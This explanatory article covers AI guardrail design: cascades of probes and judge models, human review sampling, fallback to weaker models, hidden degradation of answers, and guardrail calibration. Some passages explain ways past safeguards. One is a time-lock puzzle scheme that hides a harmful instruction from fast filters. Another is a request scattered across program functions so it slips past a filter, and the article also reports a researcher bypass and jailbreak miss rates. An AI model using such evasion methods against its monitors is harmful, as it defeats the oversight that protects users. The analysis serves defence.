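In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having them review everything the classifier allowed would have reduced the misses to 110.

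When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops, and so fails closed. This handover is triggered by repeated blocks from a working classifier, so a dangerous action that the classifier narrowly decides to allow never reaches the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

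Users are less likely to approve larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention when a system rarely asks them to decide and they can see the consequences of the decision.

### Making scarce review go further

If reviewers can't read every case, the operator can have them read a random sample. Reviewing 400 of the 10,000 cases left over each day would take 20 hours and let the operator estimate the harmful share to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the rule for expired cases is badly wrong, but the sample is too small to find rare disasters. If one case in 1,000 were harmful, the sample would probably contain no harmful cases.

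The sample should include messages that the filter didn't escalate. An algorithm that learns only from reviewed cases can become wrongly confident about some kind of message, stop sending it for review, and never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by assuming the model is unreliable at each confidence level until reviews show otherwise. Trusting the model's confidence without this check worked badly on a set of medical exam questions, where confidence was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. Even when all 20 agreed, the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time.

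Reviewers can also take the most important cases first, and Waymo told the city hearing that it had created a triage system to do this. But ranking cases can leave some kinds unreviewed. In one simulation by Lykouris and Weng, two kinds of posts waited in separate queues, and an algorithm gave reviewers posts from whichever queue was longer. Over 100,000 periods, the reviewers never saw one of the two kinds. Although 95% of the posts of that kind were harmful, the algorithm never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving a place at the front of the line for one post at a time of a kind the algorithm knew too little about.

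Review after the fact lets an action go ahead and checks it later, which suits decisions that someone can reverse. A platform can take down a post when a reviewer gets to it, and the harm is limited to the time it was up. Auto mode's unchecked edits rely on the same principle. Once a user has read a chatbot's answer, review can only correct the filter or restrict what that user does next. OpenAI uses restrictions of this kind for its models with advanced hacking abilities. If automated monitoring finds enough suspicious activity, the company may suspend a customer's access for seven days while it reviews the activity, and the customer can appeal during that time.

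Later review can also show which fallback works better. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, so auto mode's classifier may not account for the whole gap.

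A system can often get the missing information by asking the user a clarifying question. This scales well, because each user answers only about their own request. In Claude Code, the user can usually settle the doubt, because it is about whether they want an action. The answer is less reliable at the pharmacy, where the doubt is about the customer, since a poisoner can pretend to be a worried daughter. Asking can still help, because some answers call for the same response whatever the motive. If the customer says the relative is hard to wake, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance.

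## Asking a stronger model to judge

The pharmacy could also ask a model more capable than its guardrail, perhaps one that handles Hindi well, to judge the customer's message. Unlike a pharmacist, this model can't call the customer, but it replies in seconds at any hour and doesn't tire.

Running a stronger model on every message would be expensive. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a monitor about as capable as the main model could double the cost of the service. A cheap filter can instead handle most messages, such as a harmless question about opening hours, and send only the doubtful ones to the stronger model, here called the judge. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Viola and Jones used one in 2001 to find objects in images quickly.

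### How a cascade works

In Kramár and colleagues' version, the filter scores every message and the operator sets two thresholds, say 0.2 and 0.8. The system passes any message that scores 0.2 or less and blocks any that scores 0.8 or more. Messages in between go to the judge, which makes the final decision. The pharmacy message would go to the judge if the filter scored it 0.52, but would pass without review if it scored 0.03.

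Suppose the judge costs 50 times as much per message as the filter and receives 4% of messages. The filter still checks everything, so for every dollar spent on the filter, the judge adds 0.04 × 50 = 2 dollars. The two together cost 3 times as much as the filter alone, compared with 50 times as much for sending every message to the judge.

Now suppose the filter alone misses 10 of every 100 harmful requests. Six of those 10 fall in the doubtful band, and the judge catches 90% of them, or 5.4 on average, which raises the catch rate from 90% to 95.4%. The other four scored below the lower threshold, so they never reach the judge, and even a perfect judge would raise the catch rate only to 96%. To catch more than that, an operator has to widen the band or improve the filter.

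Widening the band costs more money, and it also means the judge can overturn more of the filter's correct verdicts. The calculation assumes that the 90 requests the filter caught all scored above the upper threshold. If 20 of them were in the band, the judge would miss two of those, and the catch rate would be 93.4%.

### What sends a message to the judge

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first filter was a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The main model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score was in the middle range, the cascade deferred to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the request.

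Deferring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error than Flash. The margins are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Past a certain point, deferring more prompts raised the error again.

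A likely reason for the cascade's advantage is that the two models failed on different attacks:

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories by another AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Known jailbreaks (tricks for defeating safety training) | 2.4% | 8.7% |
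| Requests buried in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Flash was the stronger judge on only two of the five types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable and more expensive model, was a worse judge than Flash at every level of spending. An operator should therefore choose a judge by its results on the guardrail's own task rather than its general ability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's cascade, in which a probe monitors every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Any exchange that scores above a threshold, however high the score, goes to a second classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe never refuses anything by itself, and a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little more computing, so Anthropic can set the threshold low. The final score is a weighted average of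 the two models' logits, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so the second classifier can't simply overrule the first.

Anthropic ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic overall. The second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flagged. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked about one request in 18.

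The system with the probe needed about a fortieth of the computing that Anthropic's best single classifier used on all traffic, and roughly an eighth of what an earlier cascade without a probe needed. That cascade, helped by newer models and other efficiency gains, had already cut computing to less than a fifth of the single classifier's. Its first stage was a separate model that needed about a third as much computing as the second. The first stage had to read everything, while only about 10% of traffic went on to the second, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computing. Security testers made some 198,000 attempts to break the system with the probe and found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any of the earlier systems.

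A suspicious or middling score shows that the filter may be wrong, but not that the stronger model would do better. Learning to defer addresses the same problem with human reviewers. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to two guardrails, the small and large versions of Llama Guard 3. They labelled past cases by whether the small model was wrong and the large one right, then trained a router to predict which new cases would fit that description. The router is a small network that takes the small model's internal state as input.

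On one test set, the small guardrail had an F1 score of 67 out of 100 and the large one 71. A router that chose perfectly between them would reach 81 while using the large model on only about 5% of cases. It would beat the large model because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. The actual router's F1 score for choosing which cases to send to the large model averaged 50 across six test sets. A simpler rule, which deferred whenever the small model's score was middling, averaged 35, though it did better than the router on one set. The router roughly matched the large model's accuracy with less delay.

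### When the cheap filter is on unfamiliar ground

All these designs rely on the first stage to select the right cases. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a first stage on actions its makers had not anticipated. This stage was a set of hand-written rules for an agent's actions, such as one against commands that delete a whole disk. Each action had a correct verdict of allow, warn, send to a person or block.

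On 630 actions of a familiar kind, the rules alone were right 95.4% of the time and the best judge alone 91.0%. Combining the two worked best. Letting a confident judge make a verdict stricter, but not more lenient, raised accuracy to 98.3% and cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9%.

On 189 unfamiliar actions, the rules were right only 48.1% of the time, while the three strongest judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Combining the rules with a judge now did worse than using a judge alone, at about 78% against about 85%. The rules raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless actions, and the judge could not cancel them because it could only make verdicts stricter. After Yang added a set of rules for cloud software, accuracy on the unfamiliar actions rose only to 56%, with no gain on databases or software packages.

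Yang concludes that the judge should take over when the traffic is unfamiliar. In the experiment, the test set determined which traffic was unfamiliar, but a deployed system would need another way to tell. The pharmacy could, for example, send every message containing Hindi to the judge, whatever the filter's score. If those messages made up another 5% of traffic, the judge would handle 9% in all, and the cascade would cost 5.5 times as much as the filter alone instead of 3. A harmful message in Hindi with a score of 0.03 would then go to the judge instead of passing unchecked. Yang replayed prepared examples, not live traffic, and the unfamiliar set is small, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to other systems.

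### OpenAI's additional checks

OpenAI holds back some of GPT-5.6's answers while it checks them. In its programming agent Codex, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. If the answer passes the automated check, it continues. Otherwise the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI promises not to switch models without telling the user, who can decline the switch and wait.

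The content of a request or answer can trigger the check, and so can an account's history. If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky, the check may run for a time on everything it sends to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. A biologist whose account is being checked this way may have to wait even when asking Sol for something harmless, such as a soup recipe.

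OpenAI's help page describes the check as automated but doesn't name the model that runs it, so the check may not involve deferring to a stronger judge. But some of OpenAI's systems from 2025 were cascades. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast classifier first determined whether a conversation concerned biology, and a second classifier that used more compute ran only after that.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of Sol and Terra and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that this causes friction for harmless users, which is partly why it offers the retry on a weaker model. OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated Sol and Luna in August.

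With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior, meaning actions by the model that depart from what its developers and users intend. The monitoring covers all external use of the model that involves tools, so no earlier flag has to trigger it. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. Before the launch, OpenAI said the monitoring could stop potentially unauthorized activity.

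### When both models make the same mistake

The 90% in the earlier calculation is the judge's catch rate on harmful requests that the filter would have let through. A judge that catches 90% of harmful requests in general may do much worse on these. If both models learned from similar data, the same disguise or unfamiliar language may mislead both. If the judge caught only three of the six harmful requests in the band, the overall catch rate would be 93%, not 95.4%.

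Cunningham and colleagues found that the type of model affects how much errors overlap. They compared the scores that a probe and two classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to extract dangerous information. The two classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe was trained on the same examples as the classifiers, so its advantage presumably came from reading the main model's activations instead of the text. A gap in those examples, such as a missing language, could still affect all three.

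Yang's results suggest that even two judges from one company can correct each other. Yang stored past verdicts for a judge to consult later, and 70% of them were correct. When the system stored only verdicts on which two Claude models agreed, 97% were correct. But the models disagreed on 38% of cases, and a live system would need another way to handle those.

An operator can test whether a filter and a judge err independently by running both on requests that people have labelled as harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 such requests and each model, without seeing the other's verdict, misses 100. If the errors are independent, the judge's 10% miss rate also holds for the requests the filter missed, so about 10 get past both. If 60 get past both, the judge catches only 40% of what the filter missed, and adding it helps much less than its overall catch rate of 90% suggests.

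The sample has to be large, because even if the errors are independent, the number of shared misses could easily vary between 4 and 16. People, or some source unrelated to either model, must supply the labels. If a similar model supplied them, a mistake common to all three would count as a correct answer. The operator should also run the test on harmless requests, to find those that both models wrongly block. Each important language and subject needs a separate test, because two models could err independently in English but almost identically in Hindi.

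### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A fast filter may also have too little computing power to predict what the main model will do with a message. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can solve this problem.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computing to open. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ordinary ways, and the attacker encodes the puzzle in the choice of wording. The main model recovers the puzzle from the wording, takes the time to solve it, and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

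This matters for a cascade because the fast filter also decides which prompts to defer. If it deferred puzzle prompts noticeably more often than innocent ones, it would be telling them apart, which the theorem rules out. So a filter that defers 4% of innocent prompts would defer only about 4% of puzzle prompts, and the judge would rarely receive one, even if it had enough computing power to solve the puzzles.

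A second theorem shows that a more powerful judge isn't enough for filters that check answers either. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another with a similar running time, along with a standard of harm by which its answers are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result matters where harm is hard to recognise in the finished text, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

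Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. They show that some models defeat such filters, but they don't show that today's models do. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their first proof may behave in a contrived way, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked just as artificial. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. That precedent justifies caution but doesn't make this particular attack likely.

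Using a simpler trick of the same kind, Anthropic's testers got a harmful request past a filter that checked only requests. They scattered the request across the functions of a program and asked the model to reassemble it. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, and testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as before. Probes go further by reading the main model's activations while it works. The theorems don't cover probes, but that doesn't prove a probe would catch a hidden instruction.

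### Delay and the judge's own doubt

If the judge takes two seconds per message and reviews 4% of messages, the average delay is only 0.08 seconds. But every deferred message is delayed by the full two seconds, and the same customers may wait every time. If the pharmacy's filter is usually unsure about mixtures of Hindi and English, customers who mix the two get slower service.

A surge of doubtful messages strains a judge just as it strains a team of reviewers, but an operator can usually add computing power faster than trained staff. If the share of messages deferred to the judge rose from 4% to 40%, the cost of the cascade would rise from 3 times that of the filter alone to 21 times. An operator who reached a spending limit, or whose judge began to time out, would again have to choose between failing open and failing closed.

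The judge can also be unsure. In Yang's system, a judge's stricter verdict counts only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the rules' verdict stands. Yang had to set this threshold by hand for each provider. On the 630 familiar actions, GPT-5.5 alone raised false alarms on 19.7% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 1.6% for each of the three Claude models. Google DeepMind's judge returns only a verdict, so the cascade has no indication of when the judge is unsure.

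Some doubts would remain however capable the judge was. Yang gives the example of a command that retrieves a stored password. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief collecting passwords may type the same command, so a judge that sees only the command can't tell them apart. The pharmacy's message also lacks a fact the judge would need, so passing it to a third, still larger model wouldn't help.

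## Giving a reduced service

The pharmacy can also answer without first finding out who is asking. A general answer without doses would give a worried daughter the information she needs about which medicines to keep apart and whom to call, while giving a poisoner little beyond what is already in the package leaflets.

If the request was harmful, a reduced answer leaves only a fraction a of the harm, and if it was harmless, the customer loses only a fraction b of what they needed. Suppose the filter is so unsure that letting a message through and blocking it each have an expected loss of $10. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a reduced answer has an expected loss of 0.2 × $10 + 0.3 × $10 = $5, half that of either alternative. When blocking and letting through are equally bad, a reduced answer has a lower expected loss than either as long as a + b is less than 1.

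A reduced answer does worse when there is little doubt about the message. Suppose letting the message through has an expected loss of 10 cents and blocking it has an expected loss of $20. A reduced answer that carries 20% of the first loss and 30% of the second has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 20 = $6.02, so the operator should let the message through. Similarly, a pharmacy that gave vague answers to every question about medicines would impose a modest loss on thousands of customers it had no reason to doubt.

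Systems reduce their service in four main ways. They give a partial or general answer, switch to a less capable model, put a user's whole account under stricter rules, or restrict an agent to actions that someone can undo.

### Partial answers

A partial answer gives general information and withholds the details that would make it useful for harm. The main model usually writes it, so that model must be able to help only in part. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this in 2025 with a method it calls "safe-completions". Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then comply in full or refuse. The newer method grades the answer instead of the request. Answers that break the safety policy lose reward, and among those that follow it, more helpful answers get more. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3 on questions that could serve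 good or harmful ends, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

Here the main model limits its own answer without a guardrail. An operator could add a guardrail and instruct the main model to give only general information whenever the guardrail's score falls in the doubtful band. The main model would then have to identify which details are dangerous, and it may be no better at that than the guardrail in a language neither handles well.

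Users seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses, varying the user's motive and the way the assistant responded. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's motive made almost no difference. The nine language models the researchers examined rarely responded this way on their own. Six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued partial compliance.

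The study measured how people felt about the answers, not whether the answers withheld enough. A customer who is satisfied with a general answer about drug interactions may not call the pharmacist, so the assistant should tell them that it has left something out.

### Stricter accounts and restricted agents

OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT applies reduced service to a whole account. The system estimates from an account's details and activity whether the user is under 18. If it is unsure, it gives the user the under-18 experience, which has tighter limits on material such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. Few deployed systems reduce service in response to uncertainty itself. An adult who is misjudged can get the full service back by proving their age.

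A wrong decision about an account is more serious than a wrong decision about one message, because it affects every conversation until the user gets it corrected, which here means handing over personal information. But an account provides evidence that a single message lacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing the software or planning to break into it. OpenAI responded with a programme that grants more permissive access based on identity and trust. The standard restrictions then act as the reduced service, which verified users can leave.

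For an agent, reduced service can mean allowing only actions that somebody can reverse. Suppose the pharmacy has an agent that reorders prescriptions, and the guardrail can't tell whether a web page contains a hidden instruction to the agent. The agent could still fill a basket but not pay, draft a message to the doctor but not send it, and archive a record but not delete it. The customer would find most of the work done and could finish it in a minute. If the page did contain a hidden instruction, the damage would be no worse than the wrong items in an unpaid basket.

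It is safer to list the permitted actions and forbid the rest than to list the irreversible ones, because irreversible actions are hard to identify. Cancelling an appointment is reversible only if nobody else has taken the slot. A web search changes nothing on the local system, but the query may send a customer's medical details to a stranger's server, and nobody can retrieve them. The restriction also works best at the start of a task, since restricting an agent partway through can do as much damage as stopping it.

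### How Claude Fable 5 switches models

Sending flagged requests to a less capable model became common practice in 2026. OpenAI reroutes flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February, to the older GPT-5.2. In June, Anthropic made the same approach central to its launch of Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's classifiers look for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, "distillation" (extracting the model's abilities to train a competing one), and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier (the most capable) language models. A flag on any of them triggers the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory, so a document the user has never opened can trigger a flag. At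 launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

If a classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has written anything, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

A classifier can also fire partway through an answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if a developer has turned on automatic fallback, the system keeps the text it has already sent, inserts a marker at the break, and has Opus 4.8 continue from there. Anthropic doesn't normally let developers give Opus 4.8 a partial answer to continue, but it makes an exception for this case.

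This gives a smoother result than starting again, but it limits the protection because the switch affects only the text that comes after it. If the classifier fires one paragraph too late, the user keeps that paragraph, and Opus builds on an opening that a more capable model wrote.

Later turns stay with Opus because the flagged text is still in the conversation, and the classifiers would check it again with the next message. Bricken and colleagues warn that resubmitting the same request to Fable 5 triggers the same block. In Anthropic's apps, the model menu therefore stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back at any time, and editing the message that triggered the block often helps. Otherwise, someone who asks one question about toxicology and then moves on to a tax return will get the weaker model for both. The switch applies only to that conversation, so it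 is much milder than a restriction on the account. If several agents are working on a task, only the one whose request was blocked moves to Opus.

Users who don't want a substitute model can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable 5 again or manually send it to a weaker model. A pause makes sense for a programmer halfway through a delicate change to a large program, who may prefer rewording a sentence to having a weaker model finish the job.

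Developers who connect to Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal by default and have to ask for the fallback to Opus. Even then, Anthropic's system fails closed, so the user still gets a refusal if Opus's own safety systems block the request or if Opus is overloaded.

Even when the switch to another model is visible, it can be hard to say which model has been tested. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A score obtained that way reflects Opus's ability at least as much as Fable's.

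### Which model takes over

Anthropic has given two reasons for switching models instead of refusing. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The other reason is safety. The substitute model knows less about the dangerous subject, which limits the harm it can do when the classifier fires. In biology, Anthropic explains, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 and so can't help a malicious user as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers detect hacking requests and hand them to Opus 4.8.

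The substitute has depended on the subject and the date:

| Date in 2026 | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Building frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June (launch) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No switch; hidden limits |
| Later that week | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| By 7 August | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |

Requests flagged as distillation also went to Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July in response to US export controls. The model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1, released in September, uses the same substitutes as Fable 5, with Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2, released in November,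 keeps strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic kept using Opus 4.8 for Fable 5's blocked hacking requests after it had a better model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* supplies the likely explanation. Opus 5 has its own classifiers for risky hacking requests, and the requests they flag fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considered Opus 5 too capable for some of the hacking requests that Fable 5 would have sent it. Opus 5 can answer biology questions under ordinary safeguards because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research tasks that worry Anthropic most. Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology, and its flagged biology requests fall back to Opus 5.

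A good substitute is therefore weak in the subject that caused the flag, however strong it is elsewhere. If an operator always fell back to the latest model in the next tier down, the protection would shrink with each release. The June system card described the substitute as the most recent Opus model. If Anthropic had kept to that rule, hacking requests would have moved to Opus 5.

### The dispute over hidden limits

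When Fable 5 launched, people who asked it for help with building frontier language models could get worse answers without being told. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's original description, which said Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness. Possible methods included altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

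Anthropic added the restriction because it worried about speeding up rival developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to ignore those terms. Anthropic concedes in the system card that it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

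After about a day of backlash, Anthropic announced on 10 June that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for the block. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

Anthropic also defended the reasoning behind its first choice, saying that visible safeguards are easier to probe and that making these ones visible would lead to more wrong blocks. Someone who gets a notice each time a classifier fires can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand that, the classifier needs a wider margin, so it blocks more people doing ordinary work. On this view, hidden limits allow a narrower classifier that blocks fewer harmless users, because someone looking for the boundary sees only an answer of uncertain quality.

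Weakening answers without notice hurts the harmless users the classifier still catches. A researcher who gets a refusal, or a notice about Opus, knows to look elsewhere or check the answer more carefully, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may take it for the best Fable 5 can do, spend a week on a training run that was never going to work, and blame the idea. Researchers who don't know their answers were weakened also can't report the error to Anthropic, so the classifier's mistakes go uncorrected. The damage extends well beyond 300 requests in a million, because everyone who works near the subject has to wonder whether each disappointing answer was weakened. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, but users still couldn't tell which answers it affected.

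Another problem with the argument from probing is that it applies at least as strongly to biological weapons, where Anthropic fears a catastrophe and expects sophisticated attackers. Yet Anthropic has shown users the switch in biology from the start, so there is little reason to hide it in the one field where Anthropic was unsure how bad the harm would be.

Some critics wanted more than a notice. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the removal of the invisible part of the policy but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that to slow AI's self-improvement, the laboratory with the best model should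 stop using it for frontier work while letting everyone else have it. A notice does not address these objections, because they concern who may use a powerful model for AI research.

### When any useful answer is the harm

Some requests have no harmless part. If the pharmacy's customer asks which of the relative's medicines a blood test is least likely to detect, the name of one drug is a complete answer. An agent asked to email a confidential file either sends it or doesn't. For such requests, a in the arithmetic above is close to 1. With b still at 0.3, a reduced answer would have an expected loss of 1 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = $13, which is worse than either blocking the request or letting it through.

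Switching to a weaker model also fails when that model is already good enough to do the harm. Any recent model can write a threatening letter to a former partner. In a more technical case in June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it produce code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Every model Anthropic then tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic reasonably took this as evidence that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, but it also means that handing the request to Opus 4.8 would have withheld nothing unless Opus's own safeguards had stopped it. Anthropic doesn't use a fallback for everything. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it blocks outright attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

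A patient attacker may also be able to collect several partial answers and combine them. An operator who judges each answer alone can keep the risk low every time and still give away the complete answer.

Reduced service can also fail harmless users when b is close to 1. A virologist whose work keeps triggering Fable 5's switch gains little from the weaker model's answer. Anthropic's remedy is to verify organisations and give them access to Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. The pharmacy's customer can't wait for verification. If the relative is already hard to wake, a paragraph on drug interactions is nearly as useless as a refusal.

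## Can the guardrail's doubt be trusted?

A fallback for doubtful verdicts has no trigger as clear as an outage's error message or a classifier's flag. The pharmacy can send its customer's message to a pharmacist or a stronger model only if something indicates that the guardrail may have misjudged it.

The guardrail's own score is the easiest signal of doubt to get. An operator can also treat disagreement between two filters as a sign of doubt, or measure how far a message is from the training data. If the filter is a general language model, the operator can ask it to rate its confidence, for example from 1 to 10.

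Each signal of doubt can fail. A filter can give an extreme score to a message it misinterprets, and two filters can agree because they make the same mistake. Unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of difficulty, since some unfamiliar messages are easy to judge and some harmful ones are written to look familiar. A model's stated confidence is also generated text, so the message being judged can influence it.

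### Two filters with equal accuracy

Suppose filters A and B each judge 1,000 messages and get 900 right. The operator can get a second opinion on only 200 messages and picks the 200 verdicts with the lowest confidence. For filter A, those 200 include 80 of the 100 errors. Filter B's errors are unrelated to its confidence, so its 200 include about 20, as a random sample would. If the second opinion is always right, A has 20 errors left among 800 automatic verdicts, or 2.5%. B has about 80 left, or about 10%, the same error rate as before.

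Good calibration would not make B more useful. B's verdicts are right 90% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence in every verdict, but the operator could not use those scores to choose which messages to review. A fallback needs a filter that reports lower confidence in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration and ranking separately on about 1,400 English items from seven safety test sets. All six general-purpose language models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the two logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples. For example, a difference of 6 gives a confidence of 99.8%, but dividing it by 3 lowers the confidence to 88%. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change how the verdicts ranked by confidence,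 so an operator reviewing the least confident half would still review the same items.

OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but was one of the worst models at ranking its verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. When Hu set aside the least confident half of its verdicts, the error rate fell only from 32% to 25%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher calibration error, but the same step cut its error rate from 17% to 8%.

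Hu also compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence. The score ranked errors best for all six models. The model's stated confidence was better calibrated but ranked errors less well, so it is a reasonable substitute when a provider hides the scores. Agreement among five sampled answers was a weaker guide.

### Errors made with high confidence

Guardrails have tended to be overconfident. When Liu and colleagues tested nine of them in 2024, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on user requests, at 14.4%. On a set of jailbreaks, its F1 score was 92.8, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

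More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guardrails tested, had a high rate of verdicts that were wrong despite a confidence above 90%. The paper's own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, did better by scoring how well a text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly.

When a guardrail uses a fallback only for messages it is uncertain about, its worst error is passing a harmful message with high confidence. If its confidence is low, a pharmacist or a stronger model may still catch the message. If it confidently blocks a harmless message, the customer may complain. But when it confidently passes a harmful one, the main model answers and the system logs an ordinary approval, so no reviewer supplies a corrected label that could improve the filter.

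Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how confident prompt-injection detectors are when they miss an attack. He tested one detector from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard test set and kept it fixed across attack types. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detector was on average at least 99% confident that the missed attacks were harmless.

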